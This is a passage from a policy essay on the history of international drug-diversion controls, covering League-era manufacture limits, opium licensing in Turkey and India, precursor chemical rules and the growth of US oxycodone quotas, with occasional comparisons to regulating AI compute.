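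Even a properly issued certificate proved only that a government had agreed to an import, not that the country needed the drug, and it put no limit on what the factories made. By January 1929, before the new board had done any work, the committee had heard about the Dutch factory and concluded that only a limit on production would control the traffic.

### The limit on manufacture, 1931

The committee's first plan would have given each country that already had factories a quota of world drug manufacture. Most delegates at the 1931 conference in Geneva rejected it because they refused to give those countries a permanent monopoly. Delevingne, who had backed the plan, stopped cooperating but continued to attend the meetings.

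Gaston Bourgois of France and the Japanese delegation produced a replacement almost overnight. It introduced yearly estimates of medical need, which the Single Convention later adopted. A new Supervisory Body would examine the estimates, and their total would cap world manufacture. The aim, according to the preamble in the US State Department's *International Convention for Limiting the Manufacture and Regulating the Distribution* (1931), was to limit manufacture to "the world's legitimate requirements for medical and scientific purposes".

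The change dealt with much of what the certificates had left uncontrolled. The Supervisory Body set estimates for countries that sent none, including those outside the treaty, so a non-member could no longer order without limit from member states. When a country's imports threatened to exceed its estimates, the Permanent Central Board could now order exporters to stop. Under the 1925 treaty it could only recommend this. The League's Assembly said in 1934 that the board had used the power several times in the past year.

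Article 11 of the 1931 convention also banned trade in any new derivative of the main opium or coca alkaloids until a government had satisfied itself that the product had medical or scientific value. Under the 1925 rules, a new derivative had been free of control until a treaty body listed it. The present UN schedules have no equivalent of Article 11 for the nitazenes.

Senator Louis de Brouckère of Belgium, who chaired the conference, hoped that other treaties would copy the system. In his closing speech he imagined a similar system for "far more dangerous drugs and far more murderous weapons". The idea of extending licensed drug control to other dangerous technologies therefore dates back to the limit on manufacture.

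Paoli and colleagues point to several loopholes that the new system left for manufacturing states, and to Article 26, which let colonial powers exclude their colonies. The treaty also did not limit opium production, and four of the main growers, China, Iran, Russia and Turkey, had not signed the early conventions.

Governments also issued licences too freely. Of the nearly 200 factories they had reported to the League by 1935, only about sixty appeared to be making the drugs in question. An unused licence does no harm by itself, but it gives legal cover to any trafficker who acquires it. The committee advised governments to consider cancelling the unused licences and to word the others to cover only what the firm actually did.

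### Clandestine factories

By the mid-1930s lawful manufacture matched medical need. In some years it fell short, and countries made up the difference from their stocks. Renborg says the remaining diversion came from thefts, forged prescriptions and a small number of unethical doctors.

The illicit traffic, however, had not shrunk. In its 1935 report, the advisory committee said that clandestine factories now supplied much of the market, even in countries with effective controls. Police discovered 54 of these factories between 1929 and 1936, including 16 in 1934 and 17 in 1935. Most were small laboratories with simple equipment. In 1934, police in the Shanghai International Settlement closed six workshops that made heroin and twenty that pressed narcotic pills.

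The committee had three kinds of evidence for the shift. Street prices had fallen, by as much as half within a few months in parts of the United States. Seized drugs now rarely carried a manufacturer's label, as one would expect if they came from secret factories. Governments' returns showed no surplus of lawful drugs for traffickers to buy.

Each of these has a weakness. Prices can fall because buyers have less money, as they did in the Depression. Traffickers can remove the labels from lawful packages, and the committee observed that they had learnt how labels led police to their suppliers. The returns came from the governments whose factories were under suspicion. Some cocaine seized in Singapore still had labels, and one batch carried what looked like the inspection seal of the Japanese government's laboratory in Taiwan. The seal may have been forged, but if it was real, an official laboratory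 had inspected drugs that ended up with smugglers.

Canada, by contrast, reported a marked shortage of illicit narcotics in 1934. Convictions there for diversion from the legal trade rose, as people visited several doctors for the same drug, forged prescriptions or broke into pharmacies. When smuggled drugs were scarce, users apparently turned to the lawful retail supply, which neither the certificates nor the ceiling on manufacture could protect.

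Still, the committee was probably right about heroin. In 1936 the world's lawful factories made about 870 kilograms of it, and police and customs officers seized 867. Since they cannot have seized everything, the illicit supply was almost certainly larger than the lawful one. Very little of the illicit heroin could have come from licensed factories, because reported medical consumption accounted for nearly all of their output.

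### Psychotropic drugs after 1971

Forty years later, governments repeated much of this history with a different group of drugs. The Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 covered sedatives and stimulants that large pharmaceutical companies made and sold around the world, and the manufacturing countries had resisted strict trade rules. The treaty has four schedules, from Schedule I, the strictest, to Schedule IV, the lightest. It required import and export authorisations only for drugs in Schedules I and II. For a Schedule III drug, the exporter had to file a declaration, which could arrive up to ninety days after the goods had left. Schedule IV drugs could cross a border with no international paperwork.

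Methaqualone, a sedative sold as Quaalude in the United States and Mandrax in Britain, began in Schedule IV. Traffickers bought the powder in bulk from lawful manufacturers in Europe and Asia, often for shipment to Colombia, where they pressed it into counterfeit Quaaludes for the American market. In 1979 the CND moved methaqualone to Schedule II, which brought it under the authorisation rules.

Traffickers responded by forging the authorisations. Suppose that an export official received an import paper for two tons of methaqualone from a small country's health ministry. If the order had been for morphine, he could have checked it against the country's estimate and seen that it was absurdly large. But the 1971 treaty has no system of estimates, so a good forgery was enough to get the methaqualone order approved. Traffickers used the same method to obtain stimulants, including fenetylline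 (brand name Captagon). The 1925 certificates had the same weakness, and the drafters of the 1971 treaty left it in place even though the 1931 solution was available to them.

Governments mostly closed the route without amending the treaty. In 1981 the UN's Economic and Social Council asked them to send the INCB assessments of their yearly medical need for Schedule II substances, and in 1991 it extended the request to Schedules III and IV. An assessment is similar to an estimate, but it is not binding, and the INCB makes no deduction when a country exceeds it. It is useful because it gives the export official a figure to compare with the order. If an order looks too large, the official can send a copy of the import paper to the government that supposedly issued it, directly or through the INCB, and hold the shipment until that government replies. The Council also asked governments to require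 import and export authorisations for Schedules III and IV.

These checks placed little burden on the exporting state, which may be why so many governments adopted them voluntarily. They also needed the cooperation of only the few countries that made most of the world's supply.

For methaqualone, the manufacturers' withdrawal probably mattered more. American officials pressed the producing countries to stop making it, and by the mid-1980s most had. The last American manufacturer also stopped, and in 1984 Congress moved the drug to US Schedule I, which ended its ordinary medical use in the United States. This worked by abolishing the licensed exception, since traffickers cannot divert a drug that nobody lawfully makes. Patients lost little because doctors had other sedatives to prescribe, whereas doing the same with morphine would have left dying patients in pain.

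### How much diversion is left

The INCB now describes diversion as a problem its system has largely solved. The UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026), a press release on the board's annual report, says that diversion of lawfully made controlled substances is "very low" and that diversion of psychotropics has "virtually stopped". It gives no figure or method for either claim.

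The INCB's *Contribution of the International Narcotics Control Board to the high-level review*, prepared for a 2014 UN meeting, made the narrower claim that diversion from lawful *international trade* had almost completely stopped, but that diversion still occurred inside countries. The 2026 press release leaves out this qualification. It matters because American prescription opioids, which a later section covers, passed into illicit use on a huge scale without any irregularity in foreign trade.

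The narrower claim is believable because it can be checked against trade records. Exporting and importing governments report separately, so if a trafficker uses a forged import document, the exporter's return shows a shipment that no importer reports. The League's secretariat identified the missing 100 tons from such returns, and a leak of that size should be visible in the same way today. Governments can also exchange authorisations through an INCB electronic system, which makes forged documents harder to use.

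But the method does not detect thefts from pharmacies, false reports on which both governments agree, or drugs that never enter the authorised trade. The 2014 document itself discusses lawfully made medicines that customers order from illegal internet pharmacies and receive by post. Such parcels cross borders, so whether they count as diversion from international trade depends on the definition.

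Independent evidence is limited. Renborg worked for the League, and Ghodse sat on the INCB for many years. Paoli and colleagues are independent, and their work supports the account of large diversion in the 1920s, but it does not test the present claim. The best indirect support is that traffickers now get their heroin and cocaine overwhelmingly from illegal crops and secret laboratories. They would have little reason to run these laboratories if they could still order pure heroin from a lawful factory, as they once could in Alsace.

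It is unclear whether the controls did more than change who supplied the illicit market. Block (1989) argues in *European Drug Traffic and Traffickers Between the Wars* that the League's suppression permanently displaced manufacture for that market. The argument is strong for heroin. Paoli and colleagues, more cautious about the long run, find that the world opiate market shrank markedly between about 1900 and 1960 but consider it debatable how much of the decline the controls caused.

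With other drugs, illicit manufacture did not always replace diverted lawful supplies. Renborg recalled that both clandestine manufacture of cocaine and the illicit traffic in it were "nil or insignificant" between the wars. He overstated the point about traffic, because officers in India, Burma and the Straits Settlements seized almost 49 kilograms in 1934, when India's estimated medical need was under 68 kilograms. Even so, large-scale secret cocaine factories appeared only decades later. Methaqualone largely disappeared from the American market after lawful production ended, while in South Africa illicit makers kept it on sale as Mandrax. Most of the tablets later sold as Captagon contained ordinary amphetamine instead of the original drug.

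The difference seems to be how easily an outsider could do the factory's work. Turning morphine into heroin takes modest equipment and one common chemical, and in the 1930s no treaty limited the supply of opium. Renborg noticed that clandestine laboratories usually opened in or near countries where opium was plentiful.

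## Diversion of raw materials: opium farms and precursor chemicals

Article 23 of the Single Convention extends control to opium farms. If a state lets farmers grow poppies for opium, it must set up an agency that chooses the districts and plots, licenses each grower and specifies how much land the grower may plant. Growers must deliver their whole crop to the agency, which has to buy it and take physical possession within four months of the end of the harvest. Only the agency may export raw opium or trade it wholesale, and only the agency and drug manufacturers may keep stocks.

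Article 24 makes it hard for new countries to enter the opium export trade. A newcomer that wants to export more than five tons a year must notify the UN's Economic and Social Council, which may only approve the plan or recommend against it. But other parties may not import opium from a newcomer on this scale without the Council's approval, so in practice the Council has a veto.

Opium is most vulnerable to diversion between the harvest and the handover to the agency. To collect it, a farmer cuts the green pods with a small blade (lancing) and scrapes off the gum that seeps out. Until the agency collects the gum, the farmer holds a narcotic that is ready to sell, and the agency knows the size of the field but not how much gum it produced.

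Farmers can also grow poppies without lancing them. They let the pods dry on the stalk, and a factory extracts the morphine from the crushed pods, known as poppy straw. Article 25 has lighter rules for this crop. The state must make sure nobody takes opium from the plants and control the manufacture of drugs from the straw, but it need not buy the harvest.

### Turkey's switch to poppy straw

Turkey was once one of the world's largest sources of illicit opium. Windle's *Preventing the diversion of Turkish opium* finds that most of it was diverted from legal farms that the state barely regulated. Turkish governments first planned to tighten their controls, and the State Department's *Airgram A-4489 From the Department of State* reports that a bill to do so went to parliament in the summer of 1970. In 1971, under strong American pressure, Turkey went further and announced a total ban on poppy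 growing, which took effect the next year.

The ban was deeply unpopular, and every party made an issue of it in the 1973 election. On 1 July 1974 a new government decreed that farmers in seven provinces could plant poppies again, three more than just before the ban, according to the US Congress's audit office, GAO. Turkey then still intended to produce about 200 tons of raw opium. But by 16 September it had told the United Nations that growers must not lance the pods, according to an editor's note in *A survey on the factors preventing opium use by poppy growing peasants*. The ban on lancing has remained in force for more than fifty years, compared with about two for the total ban.

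Turkish farmers keep the seeds, which they can sell as food, and hand over the pods to the state's Turkish Grain Board. Eurasianet's *Turkey Postcard* describes how inspectors visit the fields repeatedly to measure what farmers have planted and estimate the harvest. Poppy straw is easier to police than gum because it is bulky and contains very little morphine by weight, so a thief would need a truckload of it and a chemical plant. A farmer could still lance the pods in secret, but the blade would leave scars on pods that the farmer has to hand over.

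The government also had to make the change worthwhile for farmers. In June 1975 it announced that it would pay an average of about 18 lira per kilogram for unlanced pods. According to *Turkish Government Announces Scale of Prices* (1975), the United Nations thought the price had to be fixed before the pods were ready to lance, so that farmers knew they would not lose money by leaving them unlanced.

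The UN drug fund UNFDAC published *The Turkish Program Has Been a Complete Success* in July 1976, when it was too early to know. The later record is more convincing. Transform's *Opium Poppy* quotes a UN statement that nobody had reported a seizure of opium from Turkish poppies, in Turkey or abroad, between 1974 and 2003. Seizures are an imperfect measure because police cannot always tell where opium was grown, but a large leak would probably have led to at least one seizure in almost thirty years.

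The ban's effect on the world's illicit supply is less clear. The usual account is that growers in other countries replaced the lost Turkish opium. *A very gradual suppression* (2014) questions this, because estimates of diversion suggest either that the ban had little effect on production elsewhere or that production had already shifted to other countries in the 1960s.

### India's opium gum

India still lances its poppies and is the only country that makes opium gum for export. Its Central Bureau of Narcotics, which acts as the Article 23 agency, lists eleven other countries that grow poppies but process the straw. Before each sowing, the bureau decides how much opium to buy, sets a minimum yield per hectare and works out how much land to license. A farmer who delivers less than the minimum can lose the licence.

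The bureau does not know how much opium each farmer harvests, so it relies on a minimum yield. In 2006 the minimum in Madhya Pradesh was 54 kilograms per hectare, so a farmer with a tenth of a hectare had to deliver 5.4 kilograms. If the plants produced 7 kilograms, the farmer could sell 1.6 kilograms to a trafficker and still renew the licence.

Farmers had good reason to divert opium. In 1996 the government paid about $10 per kilogram, or $17 for deliveries above a higher threshold, while the unofficial price was $200, according to GAO's *Drug Control* (1997). *The global diversion of pharmaceutical drugs* (Paoli, Greenfield and colleagues, 2009), which draws on fieldwork, interviews and court records, compares what a farmer with the largest permitted plot could earn in 2000–04. After costs, a year's opium might bring in $23–35 if sold to the government and $990–3,260 if sold to traffickers.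 Even with lawful sales of seed and straw, a large gap remained.

The bureau licensed between 72,000 and 160,000 farmers a year from 1996 to 2006, many of them far from main roads. About 800 officials measured the fields in late autumn, and from 2003 they also used satellite images. Around the harvest, the bureau relied on village headmen to record how much gum each farmer collected every day. The headmen were usually opium growers themselves, tied by caste, family and debt to the farmers they were supposed to check. Some took a fee to certify that a crop had failed when the farmer had sold the opium. The government tried to buy their loyalty by raising their commission from 1.5% to 10% of the price of the opium.

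A higher minimum yield leaves farmers less gum to divert, but it also penalizes honest farmers after a drought, so every increase led to a political fight. In the early 1990s the government wanted to raise the minimum from 34 to 38 kilograms but settled for 37 after lobbying. It also did not always enforce the penalty for missing the minimum. GAO found that 26,739 farmers, about a third of all growers, fell short in the 1995–96 season, and that the government let them plant again on condition that they met the minimum the next year.

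In late 1997 about 30,000 growers gave up their licences in protest. The bureau issued 26,000 new ones in three days, so it must have had little time to check the applicants. Farmers then reported two-thirds of the licensed land as unharvested, and the government cut the minimum to 30 kilograms for the following year.

### How much Indian opium leaked

Published estimates of diversion in India vary widely. The *India Country Brief* (2002), by the US Drug Enforcement Administration's Intelligence Division, gives the range that officials cited most often at the time.

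| Estimate | Period | Share of lawful crop | Tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian government, as reported by GAO | Mid-1990s | About 5% | About 42 |
| US officials, as reported by GAO | Mid-1990s | 15–20% | About 127–170 |
| *India Country Brief* | 2000 crop | 10–30% | 130–390 |
| Paoli and colleagues | 1996–2004 | Not a fixed share | 185–304 |
| Paoli and colleagues | 2006 | Not a fixed share | 56 |

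The tonnages in the first two rows apply the percentages to the 849-ton crop of 1995–96.

Paoli and colleagues reached their figures by averaging two rough calculations for each year. One was 30% of the official harvest, the top of a range that the US State Department had published without giving a basis. For the other, they assumed that farmers had secretly harvested every field they reported as unharvested, at that year's average yield. For 2001 the two calculations gave 232 and 368 tons, which average 300. But India had a severe drought that year, so the crop had probably failed in many of those fields, as the farmers said.

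The study therefore cannot settle the exact amount, and it presents its range only as plausible. The Indian government's estimate of 5% is no better supported. Indian and American scientists designed a crop survey for 1996 that could have tested it, but India did not allow the Americans to take part directly, and the United States did not accept the Indian figure. The estimate looks low, since black-market buyers paid up to twenty times the official price and headmen sold false certificates. Even 5%, or 42 tons of opium, would make about four tons of heroin.

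Almost none of this diversion would appear in the trade records that the INCB compares, because most of the diverted opium stayed in or near India. Paoli and colleagues estimate that diverted opium met between a quarter and somewhat more than a third of India's illicit demand for opiates up to 2004.

The state did not account well for the opium that reached its warehouses either. A 1994 inventory found over 300 tons less than the books showed, because nobody had reconciled the records with the stock for 14 years. American officials had seen no surge of illicit opium in India and mostly blamed evaporation and poor storage, but no study tested that explanation.

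India is now moving towards straw, though not consistently. The Press Information Bureau has announced plans for more unlanced poppies and a plant that can make 100 tons of straw concentrate. Yet Outlook Business reported that the 2025–26 policy rewards the most productive straw growers by letting them switch to gum, which is easier to divert. The government said that this would reduce the risk of diversion, presumably because farmers would deliver more straw to earn a gum licence.

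On 23 October 2026 the Central Bureau of Narcotics published separate rules for gum and for unlanced straw. Gum growers may generally plant a tenth of a hectare and must deliver at least 5.9 kilograms of morphine per hectare this season to qualify for the next, according to the Free Press Journal's *MP’s Mandsaur Opium Farmers Get Relief As Centre Announces New Poppy Cultivation* (2026). The previous season's threshold was 4.4 kilograms. A minimum based on morphine is harder to cheat than one based on weight, because a farmer cannot meet it by adding other material to the gum. The Free Press Journal's *MP’s Neemuch Sees Massive Farmers’ Protest Against Opium Policy 2026-27* (2026) reported that growers were soon protesting against the morphine limits and the state's price.

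Comparing Turkey and India cannot isolate the effect of switching to straw, because India had far more opiate users near its farms, and Turkey began paying and inspecting its growers properly at the same time as it stopped lancing. The comparison does suggest that changing what licence holders handle can work better than watching them more closely, since India added satellites, police and higher commissions and still had to trust the headman at harvest time. Straw also has drawbacks. USIP's *Licensing Afghan Opium for Medicinal Use* notes that making straw concentrate is mechanised and needs much less labour, which is an advantage for a drug company but not for an Indian village that depends on lancing for income.

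### Tasmania's thebaine poppy and the American import rule

The Australian island of Tasmania also grows poppies for straw. In 1972 the federal and state governments restricted poppy growing to the island for security, according to the Parliament of Tasmania's *Poisons Amendment (Poppy Advisory and Control Board Levy) Bill 2012* (2012). Growers need a licence, and ABLIS's *Poppy Grower's Licence*, an Australian government guide, states that they must also have a contract with a drug manufacturer before they plant. An Indian farmer with spare gum, by contrast, can look for a buyer after the harvest.

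Until 2000 an American import rule held back Tasmania's sales to the United States. The "80/20 rule" of 1981 required at least 80% of American imports of narcotic raw material to come from two traditional producers, India and Turkey. The rest could come from Australia, France, Hungary, Poland and Yugoslavia. The rule was meant to limit the number of countries in the trade while keeping prices reasonable, but one of the two favored producers had the largest known diversion.

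India had another advantage because its opium gum contained thebaine, which drug companies use to make the painkiller oxycodone, while ordinary straw concentrate did not. American oxycodone manufacturers therefore depended on India, which, with its stocks depleted, failed to meet its contracts in 1994 and 1995.

Plant breeders in Tasmania then developed a poppy, called Norman, that produced thebaine instead of morphine. The poppy removed a costly step in making oxycodone, according to Vice. Its straw would also be of little use for making heroin, which requires morphine.

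The new crop did not fit the American rule, which the DEA described as guaranteeing India and Turkey 80% of the market's purchases of *morphine*. *Opium Importers Assail US Rule That Favors India And Turkey*, a news report reposted by the Media Awareness Project, says the DEA considered changing the shares to 60/40 or exempting thebaine. India and Turkey objected, and the INCB warned that a change could destabilise the lawful market. In 2000, after years of lobbying by Tasmanian Alkaloids, GlaxoSmithKline and the Australian government, the United States announced it would change its import rules. India and Turkey still had their 80% share in 2002, so the change appears to have exempted thebaine but kept the rule for morphine.

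Tasmania went on to produce about 85% of the world's thebaine, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Shake-Up on Opium Island*, and the compound was used to make OxyContin, the best-known brand of oxycodone. The new poppy probably removed a bottleneck, since manufacturers no longer had to wait for Indian gum. But it did not make American doctors prescribe more oxycodone, and national quotas on the drug could have limited output however cheap thebaine became. Tasmania's fields were secure, and the oxycodone made from their crop was diverted later, through prescriptions and pharmacies in the United States.

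### Controls on precursor chemicals

Making heroin from morphine takes acetic anhydride, which textile and drug companies also use. Methamphetamine makers have often started from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, ingredients of cold medicines. These chemicals have too many lawful uses for states to limit them to medicine and science, so Article 12 of the 1988 convention has looser rules. It lists precursor chemicals in two tables, with stricter controls on those in Table I. Governments must watch for suspicious orders, seize shipments when there is enough evidence that they are meant for making illegal drugs, and require proper labels and records for international trade. The INCB assesses which chemicals to add, and the CND decides by a two-thirds majority.

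The main check on trade in Table I chemicals is the pre-export notice. Suppose a firm in India sells two tons of ephedrine to a company in Mexico, and Mexico has asked, through the UN, to receive these notices. Before the goods leave, the Indian government must tell the Mexican government who is selling, who is buying, how much, and when and where the shipment should arrive. Mexican officials can then check whether the buyer exists and needs that much ephedrine. Since 2006, governments have been able to exchange these notices through an INCB online system.

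A notice is weaker than the import certificate for morphine. It is required only if the importing government has asked for it, and the treaty does not make the exporter wait for a reply. The 1988 convention also has no binding estimates, so for a long time officials had no national figure to compare with an order. In 2006 the CND asked governments to send the INCB voluntary estimates of their needs for ephedrine, pseudoephedrine and two other precursors, much as the Economic and Social Council had earlier done for psychotropic drugs.

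Precursor controls can also weaken once a chemical reaches its buyers, as India's did in the early 2000s. Traffickers mostly obtained ephedrine from pharmaceutical companies that had bought it, not from the licensed producers or wholesalers. *India Country Brief* counted at least 12 lawful producers of acetic anhydride, and despite government controls, police continued to seize Indian supplies on the way to heroin laboratories in Afghanistan and Burma.

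Illicit makers can also switch to an unlisted chemical. The CND added two fentanyl precursors, NPP and ANPP, to Table I in 2017. Makers turned to other starting materials, including 4-AP, which the CND listed in 2022, and 4-piperidone, which it listed in 2024. Each listing forces makers to find a new supplier or do more of the chemistry themselves, which may raise their costs. It also leads them to use simpler chemicals, which often have more lawful buyers and are harder to restrict.

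### The 1995 methamphetamine shutdown

The best-known test of precursor control came in May 1995, when the DEA shut down two companies that had apparently supplied more than half of the precursors for illicit methamphetamine in the United States. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared the periods before and after the shutdown, using DEA data on price and purity and California's records of hospital admissions, drug treatment and arrests.

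The effect was large. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Felony arrests for methamphetamine halved, but the study found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

The shutdown affected the whole country at once, so the researchers had no unaffected state to use as a control. In a before-and-after comparison, another change could have caused the effects attributed to the policy, but that is unlikely here because several independent records changed sharply around the time of the shutdown and then recovered.

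The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* reported that prices were almost back to their old level within four months, and the main health measures within about 18 months. Traffickers had found other supplies. Congress had tightened control of ephedrine tablets in 1993 but did not bring most pseudoephedrine tablets under similar rules until 1996, which left makers a close substitute.

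*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) examines a different kind of precursor control, the limits American states placed on sales of cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine in the 2000s. States acted at different times, which allowed a comparison between those that had restricted sales and those that had not yet done so. The number of methamphetamine laboratories fell by 36%, but there was no sign of a matching fall in methamphetamine use. This is probably because the rules mostly stopped people who cooked small batches from pharmacy tablets, while large laboratories, many of them in Mexico, supplied most of the market. The laws still had some benefit, since fewer home laboratories meant fewer fires and less toxic waste.

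The two studies are consistent, since precursor control had a large effect when a few suppliers fed most of the market and little effect on use when it targeted thousands of small purchases. The 2009 study, as quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, attributes the success to a "highly concentrated input supply market" and warns that it may be hard to repeat for cocaine and heroin. Production of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine was unusually concentrated. Only nine factories in the world made them, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, so governments had few producers to watch, as they do with advanced AI chips.

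Having only a few factories to monitor helps only while drug makers need what those factories sell. Mexico banned most pseudoephedrine products in 2008, and the large Mexican laboratories switched to an older recipe that uses phenyl-2-propanone (P2P) instead of ephedrine. They could make P2P from several common chemicals. The first methamphetamine made this way was weaker, but within a few years the chemists had improved it, and the drug sold in the United States was again cheap and more than 90% pure.

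## Prescription opioids in the United States: quotas that followed demand

Licensed companies, working under a government quota, made the oxycodone that helped start the American opioid epidemic. Licensed distributors delivered it, and licensed pharmacies dispensed most of it on a doctor's prescription. In 2017, lawful and illicit opioids together killed about 47,600 Americans.

### The closed system of 1970

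The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 set up what officials call a closed system of distribution. Everyone who handles a controlled drug in the course of business, from importer to pharmacist, must register with the DEA, and the drug may pass only between registrants until it reaches a patient. The Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025) describes two overlapping sets of rules, one governing people inside the system and another punishing production, sale and possession outside it.

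The Act's five schedules are ordered by strictness, unlike the UN's. US Schedule I holds drugs with no accepted medical use in the country, such as heroin, and only approved researchers may handle them. US Schedule II holds drugs that have a medical use but carry a high risk of abuse, including oxycodone, morphine and fentanyl. Controls become lighter from US Schedule III to US Schedule V, which includes some codeine cough syrups.

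The DEA, a law enforcement agency, places drugs in these schedules. It must first ask the health department for a scientific evaluation, and it may not control a drug if the department advises against it. *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers* (Marks, 2025) argues that the DEA has since taken over much of the scientific work that Congress gave to health officials.

The DEA also sets a yearly production quota for each drug in US Schedules I and II, which caps the total that all American manufacturers may make. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimates medical need, but the DEA sets the total. It then divides that total among the companies that make the drug in bulk and gives separate quotas to those that turn it into tablets. Brookings' *Bound by quota* also describes a limit on each manufacturer's stocks, based on its past sales and other outflows.

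Manufacturers and distributors report their transactions in the most tightly controlled drugs to a DEA database called ARCOS. They must also report suspicious orders, such as unusually large ones. If a registered company or doctor breaks the rules, the DEA can start proceedings to revoke the registration, but the holder can keep using it until the proceedings end unless the DEA issues an immediate suspension order.

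The DEA section that sets the quotas also prepares the American estimates under the UN treaties, so the treaty ceiling was not an independent check on American consumption.

### How the oxycodone quota grew

The quotas up to 2018 in this table come from the *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. The last quota comes from the DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) and leaves out a small amount for conversion into other drugs.

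| Year | Oxycodone quota, kg | Multiple of 2002 quota |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 34,482 | 1.0 |
| 2013 | 153,750 | 4.5 |
| 2014 | 149,375 | 4.3 |
| 2015 | 141,375 | 4.1 |
| 2016 | 139,150 | 4.0 |
| 2017 | 101,500 | 2.9 |
| 2018 | 95,692 | 2.8 |
| 2026 | 50,238 | 1.5 |

The 2013 quota was enough for more than five billion 30-milligram tablets, or at least 16 for every American. It was 346% higher than the 2002 quota, though Axios' *DOJ watchdog slams DEA for approving large surge in opioid production* (2019) and other news reports put the increase at 400%.

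Shipments also grew, from 8.4 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills in 2006 to 12.6 billion in 2012, with 76 billion shipped over the whole period. The Washington Post published these counts in 2019 after going to court for the ARCOS data, which the DEA had been collecting throughout.

The quota failed to restrain this growth because the DEA inferred medical need largely from what companies were selling and expected to sell. Suppose doctors prescribe 10% more oxycodone this year. Sales rise by 10%, the manufacturers apply for more, and the DEA raises next year's quota to match. No one has to show that the extra prescriptions were medically justified. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it based each laboratory's allowance of computing power on the previous year's use.

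The DEA at first tried to resist when sales of OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone, rose steeply. It asked the maker, Purdue Pharma, to justify its requests, and in 2002 it set lower oxycodone quotas. It then let the quotas rise for a decade. It told congressional auditors that it was hard to find a level that would supply patients and still limit abuse. This was difficult, but the DEA had the legal power to be stricter because its regulations already let it consider "any relevant factor". In 2017 its acting head, Chuck Rosenberg, used the same regulations to cut the oxycodone quota by about a quarter.

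### Marketing and medical need

Manufacturers helped create the demand that the quotas followed. Purdue launched OxyContin in 1996 and marketed it largely for chronic pain, a much bigger market than cancer pain. OxyContin prescriptions for pain unrelated to cancer rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002. Patients who wanted a stronger effect could crush the tablet to release the whole dose at once. In 2007 Purdue and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug, and the penalties came to $634 million.

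Doctors were also under pressure to treat pain more seriously, so a rise in prescriptions after a marketing campaign does not prove that the campaign caused it. The economists Abby Alpert, William Evans, Ethan Lieber and David Powell found better evidence by comparing states. When OxyContin went on sale, five states required doctors to prescribe such drugs on triplicate forms, one copy of which went to the state. Purdue expected doctors there to resist and marketed the drug less. Those states received much less OxyContin than the others, and their overdose deaths grew more slowly for the next two decades, even though they soon dropped the forms. The forms may also have made doctors more cautious, so the comparison cannot fully separate their effect from that of marketing.

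Most of these prescriptions were lawful, which was the problem for the closed system. Neither the Single Convention nor the 1970 Act specifies how much pain justifies an opioid. Once doctors accepted the drug for back pain, a much larger quantity counted as legitimate need, with no change in the law.

### Kermit, West Virginia

Some orders were too large for any medical explanation. Kermit, West Virginia, is a town of about 400 people. According to a 2018 report by the House Energy and Commerce Committee, McKesson, one of the three largest American drug distributors, shipped the town's Sav-Rite pharmacy an average of 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day in 2007.

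That was 24 pills a day for every resident, including children. If each patient took four a day, the pharmacy would have needed about 2,400 patients, six times the town's population. Some customers did come from elsewhere, but people driving a long way to a small pharmacy for opioids is itself a warning sign. McKesson had set a threshold of 8,000 pills a month for checking such orders, and Sav-Rite was receiving about 290,000, 36 times as many.

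McKesson therefore had a rule that would have caught these orders on the first day of any month, but it kept shipping. When the company agreed to pay $150 million in 2017 to settle federal allegations, the Justice Department said its Colorado warehouse had filled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in about five years and reported 16 as suspicious.

The DEA might not have noticed even if McKesson had reported more. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the DEA's central database of suspicious orders held reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. Those eight had special agreements to report to headquarters. The regulations required the others to notify their local DEA office, but local offices mostly did not upload the reports they received, and the DEA could not find them when the inspectors asked.

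ARCOS was more complete, but slow. Some companies reported monthly and others quarterly, so DEA analysts waited until 2018 to build their lists of suspect buyers for 2017. The database also tracked drugs only as far as the pharmacy. Prescription records were in separate state systems, and some of these restricted federal investigators' access.

Getting a registration was also easy. With 1.7 million registered handlers, the DEA rarely investigated doctors before approving them, and only two of its field divisions routinely checked new pharmacies. A doctor who lost a registration could apply for another the next day. One doctor who did so after moving to another state was approved over the objections of the office that had revoked the first registration.

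### Fewer suspensions, and the 2016 law

The DEA issued 59 immediate suspension orders in the 2011 fiscal year, 14 in 2013 and five in 2015. Officials offered several explanations for the fall. One, that a campaign against Florida pain clinics had inflated the earlier numbers, accounts for only part of it. Florida received 65 of the 142 orders issued from 2010 to 2012, but the DEA still issued about 26 a year in the rest of the country, compared with fewer than nine a year nationwide from 2013 to 2017.

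Another explanation involves a case against Cardinal Health, also one of the three largest distributors. In February 2012 a federal judge temporarily blocked a suspension order against the company because the DEA had not shown him how it posed an imminent danger. When the DEA produced the rest of its evidence later that month, the judge let the order take effect but criticised the agency for holding evidence back. DEA lawyers then asked investigators for stronger cases. Investigators, who already got on badly with the lawyers, became reluctant to bring them cases.

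The drug industry also pressed for a change in the law, and in April 2016 Congress passed the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act by unanimous consent. It requires the DEA to show a substantial likelihood of an *immediate* threat of death, serious harm or abuse before it suspends a registration. Robert Patterson, a former acting head of the DEA, said investigators could not meet this test if the harm had happened a year before they presented the case, but he thought prompt work would solve the problem. John Mulrooney, the DEA's chief administrative judge, wrote that the law made it nearly impossible to suspend a distributor or manufacturer.

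The Washington Post and *60 Minutes* reported in 2017 that drug companies had spent more than $100 million over three years lobbying Congress on this bill and others. They also reported that a former DEA lawyer working for the industry had helped write the bill. Joseph Rannazzisi, who ran the DEA's diversion office until 2015, said the industry had used its influence to weaken enforcement.

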